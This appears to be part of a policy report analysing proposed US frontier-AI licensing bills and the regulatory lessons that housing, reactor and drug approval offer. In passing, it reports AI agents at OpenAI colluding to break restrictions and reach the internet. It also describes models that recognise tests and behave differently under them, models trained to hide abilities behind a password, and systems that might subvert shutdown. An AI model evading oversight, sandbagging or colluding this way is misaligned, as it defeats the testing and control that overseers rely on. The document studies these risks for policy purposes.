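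| Expiry of the law | None | None | None for the ban |

### A review that the government may skip

S. 5616 would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The office would design a test of whether a model made it easier to create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats. The developer would run the test and submit the results with a notice that it planned to deploy the model. The office could review the results against standard rubrics and prohibit the model if the developer had not reduced the risks enough. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison.

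The office had 90 days for a review, counted from its "acceptance" of the notice (section 5(d)(5)). The bill set no deadline for accepting a notice and didn't list what a complete one must contain, so an official could have delayed the start of the 90 days, much as California cities do with completeness checks. If a developer asked for a second review, the 90 days ran from the day the office received the request. The drafters could have used the same wording for the first review.

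A late review would not have delayed a release, however, because section 9(a) barred only models that the office had already prohibited. The bill also had no waiting period, so a developer could have tested a model, sent the notice and released the model on the same day. The office could still have prohibited the model weeks later, but if it was open-weight, people might already have downloaded it.

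The Commerce Secretary could have closed this gap under section 8(e), which allowed regulations on timelines. Regulations under the same clause could also plausibly have led to an effective ban. If the Secretary had ordered developers to wait for the end of the review, the office could have delayed accepting a notice while it asked for any extra material it considered necessary (section 5(d)(4)). After acceptance, a developer might have waited 95 days for a refusal, another 95 for a second refusal and 90 for the Secretary's ruling on appeal, or 280 days in all. If a model loses half its commercial value every six months, it would have been worth about a third of its original value by then.

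The test could also have become stricter or looser without an amendment. Section 5(c) required the office to compare what a person could do with each model to what they could do without any covered frontier model. If ten covered models on the market already gave dangerous help with a virus, an eleventh that added nothing new would still exceed this baseline, and refusing it would protect almost nobody. But models trained below the computing-power threshold counted towards the baseline. As these models improved, the baseline would rise, and a large model could pass while giving more dangerous help than one that had failed two years earlier.

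Approval was at least as likely to become a formality as a ban, since the bill said the office "may" start a review but did not require one. The bill authorised $50 million in total, which Congress would still have had to appropriate, and required eight agencies to lend at least one employee each. A small office might have read only the largest companies' notices. It would also have been evaluating the results of tests that developers ran on their own models, and a developer that made little effort to elicit dangerous answers would have had good results to report.

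The office would have had to explain any prohibition and report the number and outcomes of its reviews to Congress every year, so Congress would have noticed if the reviews stopped. The office could not have required tests for other kinds of risk, which would have limited a build-up of requirements like the one reactor builders faced. But a model likely to evade its developer's control could then have passed, unless the problem also showed up as a hacking risk.

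Only a refused developer could appeal, and the department itself handled the appeal. The Secretary could confirm or change the decision as he or she considered appropriate. The bill did not mention courts, though American law generally lets a company challenge an agency's final decision in court.

### Licences for the verifiers

The FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold but relies on private inspectors, and a developer's duties grow with its size. Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model by the time the model is deployed. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also register with the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework, and pay an outside auditor to check each year that it follows the framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least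 $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough.

Section 4(k) forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without registering, as a licensing law would. To register, the company only has to file its names, addresses, owners and contacts and pay a fee. The bill gives officials no safety grounds for refusing.

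The Commerce Department would license verifiers instead of models. A verifier reports to the department and the developer at least every six months and recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. No clause requires a favourable opinion before release. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and only the Secretary can order a stop.

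Verifiers would have to apply an unusually demanding test. Under section 2(1), a developer has done enough to reduce catastrophic risk if a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. At 3%, the expected harm is $30 billion and the model fails. A verifier would therefore need to distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance for an event that has never happened. If the developer doubled its forecast of the benefits, the model could pass with twice the expected harm.

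To license a verifier, officials must find that every element of its plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses meet this criterion (section 3(c)(2)(B)). An honest applicant may not be able to promise that. Officials have 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for deciding on an application. Under section 5(b), very large developers don't have to hire a verifier until a year after the department licenses the first one with room for clients, so the duty never begins if the department never licenses one.

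A condition that nobody could meet stopped new reactors in California, but under this bill such a condition would stop the safety checks while the models went ahead. States could do little about it, because section 9 bars them from imposing new auditing and verification obligations on developers, even before federal verification starts. The yearly audits would continue, but they check only whether a company keeps to its own framework. Congress would at least learn of the problem, because its audit office must report every year on how many verifiers hold licences and how independent they are.

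Licensed verifiers could also become lenient. Developers choose and pay them, as English developers chose and paid private building inspectors. Section 5(q) protects a verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. There is a reasonable case for this protection, because few firms would take on the work if one mistake could expose them to claims for billions of dollars, and then there might be no verifiers.

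As a partial substitute for lawsuits, the bill takes away a verifier's licence if the models it verified turn out to fall short, unless the verifier had found the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. This penalizes carelessness, but it also gives verifiers a reason to recommend every correction they can think of, since an unnecessary one does them no harm and a missing one might close their business. Requirements could accumulate through verifiers' reports even if the law never changed.

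The department, by contrast, can only narrow coverage. Section 3(f) lets it raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator that keeps extending its reach. But if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, officials would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover those models.

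### Emergency orders and their limits

Section 8 lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, but must give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem before issuing it, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, based on written findings.

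If the Secretary misses these deadlines, the restriction ends. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. Few of the permitting laws described earlier place the consequences of official delay so firmly on the authority.

At the hearing, the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order, and it must give the developer all the information it relied on. The Supreme Court placed a similar burden on Maryland's film censors, but it also required a prompt ruling by a judge. Under the bill, the Secretary or an officer the Secretary picks hears the case. Federal judges can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's 18-day shutdown in June would have ended before any ordinary court review under this bill too, but the company would have received a written description of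 the danger and the conditions for lifting the order.

A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times with new findings. A developer can challenge each final order or renewal in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The judge can overturn an order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which is hard to prove when the evidence is technical.

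The definitions could make the bill an effective ban. Section 2(13) defines an imminent risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute in certain ways to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Together, these definitions don't require the disaster to be close, as the ordinary meaning of "imminent" would, so it may be enough that the risk exists today.

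A Secretary who believed that every highly capable model carried such a risk could therefore restrict all of them and renew the orders every 90 days. Unlike the verifiers' test, the test for an order would not count a model's benefits, so an order could stop a model that a verifier had found acceptable. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, each order would also apply to later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. A judge might reject such a broad reading of "imminent", and the Secretary would have to send Congress every order within three days. Those checks are useful, but the drafters could prevent the problem more simply by defining "imminent" in terms of time.

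Section 8 could also go unused. The Secretary "may" issue an order, and nothing requires the Secretary to answer a verifier's warning. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, much as the Atomic Energy Commission promoted the reactors it regulated. Section 8 gives nobody outside the government a right to demand an order or a hearing on why the Secretary did not issue one, whereas neighbours can sue over a building permit.

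Supporters of the bill can fairly point to section 8(l), which responds to this summer's events and would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge in court any other restriction imposed for that reason. The government might still issue an export order for another reason, such as keeping American technology from a rival country. And a company that depends on officials' goodwill is unlikely to sue over a phone call asking it to wait.

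### Would a superintelligence ban leave anything to approve?

The bill from Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had opened and made its rules. After that, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would submit plans to the department before development and need its final approval before public deployment.

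If the definition of superintelligence is broad enough, the department will have no advanced models left to approve. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, gives two definitions, and a system needs to meet only one. The first covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government. The second covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so.

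The word "match" extends the ban to AI that equals human reasoning, which is usually called artificial general intelligence. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability. On September 3, the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, OpenAI released its Astra model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If it does qualify, the ban would cover a model that people were already using, along with every stronger one.

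A narrower reading is possible, because "human performance" could mean that of the average adult or the best specialist in each field, and "a broad range" could mean twenty tasks or nearly all of them. The department could still approve many powerful systems if it chose the best specialists and nearly all tasks, but choosing the average adult and twenty tasks would require it to ban models that millions of people use at work.

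The bill also bans systems with what it calls superintelligence precursor characteristics. According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request, so a ban based on the capacity to deceive would cover nearly all of them. A ban on models that deceive their operators without being asked would be far narrower.

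It is also unclear whether a developer could avoid the ban by fixing a model. The September 3 announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, lists systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those the bill would ban. But in the summary, the department would supervise the removal of that ability, which suggests that a corrected model could be allowed. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, so the bill doesn't seem intended to ban everything useful.

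The pause could also become an effective ban, even with a narrow definition. It ends when the department is running and has rules, and the sponsors' summary gives no date for either. Developers, like California's utilities, could do nothing to speed this up, and a president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving the department's top posts empty. Heavy penalties would add to the effect. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty", so where the rules were unclear, a cautious company would avoid anything that might break them.

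A president who wanted faster AI development would instead have an incentive to open the department and publish weak rules, since that is the quickest way to end the pause. This is the most plausible way for approval under the bill to become a formality. Officials could measure "human performance" with a test so hard that no model counted as superintelligent, then approve whatever developers submitted. Developers would press for such rules because every week of the pause would cost them money.

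The two-stage review also resembles the old reactor licensing process. A developer might spend billions of dollars training a model after the department had accepted its plan, and only then learn what final approval required. Reviewers might also hesitate to refuse a finished model if the company's future depended on it.

Supporters think the danger justifies these drawbacks. Sanders argues that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced systems. The announcement cites a July incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI reached the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. Casar told reporters that letting companies set their own limits "is not how this works in any other industry". Some AI company employees also back the bill, including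 the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. For anyone who agrees with him, preventing that would justify losing many useful models.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause unless other countries agree to one. President Trump told the United Nations in the same week that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The bill requires the government to seek international agreements to pause, but the American pause doesn't depend on them.

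### Tests that nobody can fail

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill, S. 2938, that would require developers to take part in government tests but not to pass them. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, and no later step. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up an evaluation programme. The text on congress.wiki bars anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without complying with the developer's duties under the bill, and sets a fine of at least $1 million a day.

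Those duties include handing over code, training data and model weights on request, according to the bill tracker LegisTrack. A developer that meets them has complied, however badly its model performs. The programme would look for a wider range of dangers than the office in S. 5616. CongressDocket, another tracker, lists loss of control, scheming, threats to critical infrastructure, and significant erosion of civil liberties or markets.

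The bill could become a formality if developers hand over their files and release their models whatever the testers find. It could delay releases if officials keep asking for more material, because a developer with an unanswered request can't be sure it is complying. Still, there is a good argument for testing before setting a pass mark, because the programme would give Congress evidence for deciding what to regulate. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so lawmakers would have to look at the results.

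Hawley and Blumenthal see their bill's attention to extreme scenarios as a strength, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. They argue that both parties still want to tackle the riskiest AI, despite the White House's objections to heavy regulation.

Another proposed framework would require the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted in June that CAISI could not block a model, and that a developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The constraint on developers would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. If CAISI could finish ten thorough evaluations a year and developers submitted 25 models, 15 would be released without a completed evaluation. Developers could improve their chances of avoiding one by submitting at busy times.

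The Institute for Security and Technology also criticised the framework for not defining "severe risk", the term on which its evaluations, whistleblower protections and liability rules all depend. Congress left a similar gap in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, and four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

### Fixed waits and powers after release

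In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply to work inside the company, which a review before public release could miss. Amodei also supports outside testing and giving the government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

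A fixed wait has a practical advantage over a review because no official has to accept a notice or declare a file complete. But it protects people only if someone uses the time to test the model and can act on the results. If officials could extend the wait whenever testing ran late, it would soon resemble the review periods that California's developers learned to distrust.

The European Union's AI Act is already in force, and it lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. Because developers don't have to apply for approval, the Commission can't effectively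 ban models by leaving applications unanswered. It has to find a dangerous model and build a case against it while people are already using it, much as the FDA did when it tried to withdraw Makena.

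## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

Frontier models differ from housing, reactors and medicines in several ways, each of which limits what regulators can learn from those cases about licensing AI. When the FDA set out to withdraw Makena, it could point to a failed trial. A regulator who wanted to refuse a frontier model would have no evidence that clear, because researchers haven't agreed on what a safe model would have to do in a test. Models also go out of date within months, can cause harm before anyone releases them, and in some cases can't be recalled.

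### Criteria for a product without a fixed use

The reviewer of a heart drug knows which patients will take it and what result would count as success, and crash tests imitate common accidents. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that developers don't train general-purpose models for any one task, so a regulator can't write a standard around the intended use. The FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, but each had a defined medical purpose.

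The most detailed design for AI licensing, Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), borrows from how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft. A developer would need permission before a large training run. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to test each one. The developer would then run the experiments on the finished model, and the regulator would check the results before allowing release in specified settings.

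Salvador thinks drawing up the list of requirements may be the greatest obstacle. The FAA's rules for large airliners contain thousands of detailed conditions based on decades of experience. One requires a way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit if the pilots collapse. AI regulators would have to imagine most failures before they happened. Daniel Carpenter, who had earlier studied the FDA's deadlines, and Carson Ezell raised the same doubt in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). In a passage that *Certified Safe* quotes, they argue that approval works where there are "large samples and well-defined risks", which AI doesn't offer. They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", where regulators assume that future harms will be no worse than past ones.

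Regulators could write precise criteria anyway, but these would soon be outdated, since models usually score near the top of a new benchmark within a few years. The forum post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* imagines a safety researcher who is worried about a new model, but whose manager wants her to concentrate on legal tests that everyone knows are out of date.

### Tests that a model may recognise

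Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that cut their emissions only during official tests. An AI model may also behave differently during tests, even if nobody designed it to.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to read transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than those companies' older ones. But the researchers asked the models to make this judgement, so they measured whether models can recognise tests, not how often models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

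The evidence on whether models act more safely when they suspect a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, some of which involved controlling a robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where its written reasoning showed it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. However, *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one case, a model suspected a test, considered that refusing might be the right answer, and carried out the task anyway. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which studied 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of evaluation awareness they measure.

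A test for a dangerous ability is better evidence for refusing a model than for approving it. A model that breaks into a practice network can hack, but one that fails may lack the skill or have held back, or the testers may have given up too early. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and testers catch six of them without wrongly flagging any safe ones. The other four pass along with the 90 safe models, so passing only reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 4%.

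### What could stand in for objective criteria

Regulators could set duties for the developer instead of standards for the model. The developer might have to protect the model from theft during training, run agreed tests on the exact version it will release, and report incidents. An inspector can check whether a developer has done these things almost as easily as a planner can measure a cottage. The inspector would need to confirm that the released model is the one that was tested, because researchers have shown that a developer can train a model to hide its abilities until someone enters a password. A developer could still release a dangerous model after performing every duty.

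Criteria for a single danger, such as hacking, are also easier to write than criteria for safety in general, but they can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of.

For everything else, developers could submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety already use them. Safety cases suit a young science because the law doesn't have to list every test in advance. But deciding whether the argument is convincing requires the kind of discretion that slowed housing in Los Angeles. England's building regulator had the same problem with its broadly worded rules.

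An official who doesn't understand a safety case may approve or refuse it simply because it's long. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes questions that would reveal this lack of understanding. Officials would have to identify the claims their decision depends on, explain what they might have misjudged if the decision proved unsafe six months later, and estimate what would be lost by declining or delaying. The last question is especially useful because few reviewers in the permitting histories had to write down what would be lost by a delay.

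### Reviews that outlast the product

A 90-day review lasts nearly twice as long as a leading AI model typically stays ahead, whereas an 18-month review takes up less than 4% of a reactor's 40-year life. The Decoder reports that the lead in a capabilities index compiled by the research group Epoch AI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no later model has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI.

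The seven-week figure overstates the problem, since people keep using a model after a better one appears. The harm from delay also depends on whether all developers wait equally long. If every developer waits 90 days, none falls behind the others, and users get each model three months late. If one waits 30 days and another waits 200, the model held for 200 days may no longer be worth releasing. Predictable review times are therefore more valuable for AI than for reactors, even if the reviews aren't especially short.

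The fast pace also gives developers a reason to cooperate. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they need the FDA's trust for the next application. *Certified Safe* argues that the same is true of AI developers, because a company caught cheating could fall behind while regulators examine its next model more closely.

Developers also change models after releasing them, and Guha and colleagues ask when an update is large enough to need a new licence. Developers will put off fixing bugs if every change needs one, but an approved model can gradually become a different one if no change does. The FDA has begun to let makers of AI medical devices describe planned changes in advance, so that the original approval covers them. This is harder for a general-purpose model, whose developer may not know what an update will change until after testing it.

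### Few applicants and few reviewers

Only a handful of companies train frontier models. Salvador counts this as an advantage, because a regulator could study each model closely. But having so few applicants would make approval statistics nearly useless. Suppose an authority decides ten applications a year and becomes much stricter, so that the chance of approval falls from 90% to 70%. It would still have about a 15% chance of approving at least nine of the next ten. With 200 applications a year, the change would be obvious. Outsiders would therefore have to judge an AI regulator by its individual decisions and the reasons it publishes for them.

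The number of applications might not stay manageable. Guha and colleagues note that small models keep catching up with larger ones, so a regulator that wanted to cover all the dangerous models might have to keep lowering its threshold.

Reviewers are scarce as well. The FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors and other experts. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) found that the EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, offers senior technical staff about $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute also has priority access to national supercomputers, while the EU office's plans for computing power are unclear. Computing power affects test results, because the institute has found that models succeed at more hacking tasks when testers have a larger budget.

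Even a well-equipped institute can fall behind. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the British institute has documented models completing hacking tasks that normally require a professional with more than ten years' experience. The paper concludes that compulsory testing would be "necessary but not sufficient", because a model might conceal its abilities from testers.

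Developers largely decide what independent evaluators test, how long they get and what they can publish, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised some evaluators access like that of employees, but disputes over publishing the findings soon followed. State laws have only begun to address developers' control over evaluations. California's new law lets organisations qualify as official evaluators but doesn't require developers to use one, and Illinois will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

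Approval rules could help secure enough time and access to test a model, because a regulator can refuse approval until it gets them, while a voluntary evaluator can only complain.

### Harm before release and after it

A licence to release a model doesn't cover how the developer uses the model before release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how companies use models internally with fewer safeguards, including versions trained to comply with any request. These models may be able to read a company's private code or start new training runs. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's restrictions in July were still being tested, so a release licence would not have stopped them.

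Legal coverage of AI companies' internal use of their models is patchy. Kwon and Casper say the Hawley–Blumenthal bill could be enforced only against systems released outside the company, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the European law's coverage as an open question. Reactor and drug regulators start much earlier. Federal inspectors work inside nuclear plants, and the FDA sees a trial's plan before patients take the drug. Those histories support some checks during AI development, but the checks are harder to enforce because a regulator can see a half-built reactor but may not know that an internal model exists. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a company could secretly copy a model after supervised training, and its proposal relies partly on whistleblowers to reveal the copying.

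Regulators also can't correct a mistaken approval if the developer has published the model's weights, because nobody can recall or switch off the copies that strangers have made. In 2024, by contrast, the FAA grounded every Boeing 737-9 MAX until inspections could take place. In 1937 FDA staff recovered the remaining 234 gallons of the poisonous medicine that led to the 1938 drug law. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in June because the model ran on computers the company controlled.

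Approving a product early and demanding proof later, as the FDA does for some cancer drugs, could therefore work for a hosted model but not for an open-weight one. A regulator could instead approve an open-weight model in stages. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes options such as gradual release and hosted access. For example, a developer might have to run a model on its own computers for some months before publishing the weights.

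Foreign developers may ignore the regime. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and many of those open models are Chinese. If American regulators refuse a model, people may be able to download something similar within months. Even a short delay could be valuable if software companies used it to repair the flaws the model had found. After that, the refusal would mainly restrict American developers and their customers, much as the FDA's e-cigarette rules restricted the firms that obeyed them. It would do little more unless other governments adopted similar limits.

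### What should silence mean?

Any review deadline needs a default rule for applications that the authority hasn't decided in time. Let p be the chance that an undecided model would cause serious harm, L the size of that harm, and B the benefit if the model is safe. If silence means approval, the expected loss is p·L. If silence means refusal, the expected loss is (1 − p)·B, because the public may be going without a safe model. The two losses are equal when

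p = B/(B + L)

If the harm would be 999 times as large as the benefit, refusal is a better default than approval only when the chance of serious harm is above 0.1%.

People who agree about everything except p can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose an optimist puts p at 0.01% and a pessimist puts it at 1%, and both expect a loss of about 1 from refusal. The optimist expects a loss of about 0.1 from approval and prefers it, while the pessimist expects a loss of about 10 from approval and prefers refusal. Nobody can settle this disagreement by measuring p yet. The FAA can require a rocket company to calculate the expected number of casualties from a launch and keep it to 0.0001 or less, but *Certified Safe* finds no reliable method for estimating the probability of most AI risks.

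An undecided official might give the optimist's estimate 90% of the weight and the pessimist's 10%. The average is 0.109%, just enough to favour refusal, so the official would refuse because of a view they think is probably wrong. Unlikely benefits can also change the decision. If there is a 1% chance that the model would bring a benefit of 1,000 instead of 1, the expected benefit is about 11, and the break-even chance of harm rises to about 1.1%. Someone who counts only the unlikely disasters, or only the unlikely breakthroughs, can get almost any answer.

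The formula treats silence as final, but officials can usually still decide later. B should then include only the benefit lost during the extra wait, and L only the harm done before someone can withdraw the model. In this table, the full benefit of a new model is 1 and the other numbers are invented.

| Undecided application | Benefit lost by waiting | Harm before withdrawal | Refusal is better if the chance of harm is above |
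|---|---|---|---|
| Small update to an approved hosted model | 0.1 | 1 | 9% |
| New hosted model with no known dangerous ability | 0.25 | 9 | 2.7% |
| The same model with open weights | 0.25 | 99 | 0.25% |
| Model with a known dangerous ability | 0.25 | 999 | 0.025% |

On these numbers, a regulator's silence could reasonably mean approval for the small update and refusal for the model with a dangerous ability. A law could attach such defaults to tiers that already exist. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all apply stricter controls as a model's capabilities increase, and governments have set thresholds by training compute. But someone has to assign each model to a tier before the review is finished. Compute is a poor guide to danger, and a model that hid its abilities in early tests would get the lenient default.

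As in drug review, the applications still undecided at the deadline may be riskier than average. If a missed deadline counts as a refusal, the authority should face some penalty for lateness, or it could build up a backlog like the EPA's.

### Would licensing be premature?

Anderljung and colleagues' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) supported licences only for activities that might cause large-scale harm and that other rules couldn't control. It warned that licensing the models of 2023 could be an excessive burden. But it suggested that more dangerous models might need licences for development as well as release, because someone could steal a model before its release.

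Guha and colleagues were more sceptical. They thought a regulator might regulate the wrong thing. If someone needs a laboratory to make a pathogen, controlling laboratories and their supplies may protect people better than controlling the model that gives them advice. They also feared that licensing would entrench large companies, as high approval costs have done in medicine. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of their work, adds that a new agency and its standards would take months or years to establish.

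The critics and supporters agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Salvador also thinks that writing the criteria and proving that a model meets them are the hardest parts, and wants governments to improve testing before they depend on it. Guha and colleagues suggest trying out products under a regulator's supervision before requiring licences. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to prepare a licensing regime while the tests are still poor.

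Events since 2024 have weakened the case for waiting. The argument that models added little to what anyone could find in a library was fairer in 2024 than it is now. The realistic alternative to a licensing law may also have become further improvised restrictions like those of June 2026. The warnings about reviewers and incumbents still apply, since a new statute wouldn't create expertise.

### When a near-ban is the right result

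If a model is dangerous enough, a regime that approves almost nothing is working as intended. Guha and colleagues' list of 2023 proposals includes calls to stop developing large language models, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time*.

This view is stronger than it may sound. Suppose a system might escape human control, and the harm if it did would be a million times the system's benefit. Refusing it is then better if the chance of disaster is above about one in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, testers would need about three million independent trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange if the model can recognise a test. An honest reviewer would have to refuse every such system until researchers found a better kind of evidence. Nobody could undo the disaster, whereas after a refusal people would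 keep the models they already had and might still get the benefits of the new ones later.

Even someone who accepts all this can object to enacting the ban as an ordinary licensing law. Congress could instead enact an open ban with rare exceptions, like Germany's rule against building beside motorways. Developers would then know not to spend billions of dollars on an application, and voters would know whom to hold responsible. An open ban can also be limited to the most dangerous systems, while reviewers who quietly refuse everything may also block useful ones. An open ban would also last longer, because if a ban exists only through reviewers' caution, a new president can end it by replacing them, without a vote in Congress.

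Supporters of a near-ban could answer that Congress may never pass an open ban, and that a strict licence would protect people in the meantime. They could add that a reviewer can judge each system as it arrives, even though nobody can yet define the dangerous class of systems precisely, as the trouble with the word "match" in the Sanders–Casar bill shows. Congress could gain both advantages without hiding the law's purpose. A licensing statute could state that Congress expects few or no approvals for systems above a certain level, name the evidence that would change this, and require a vote on the question every few years.
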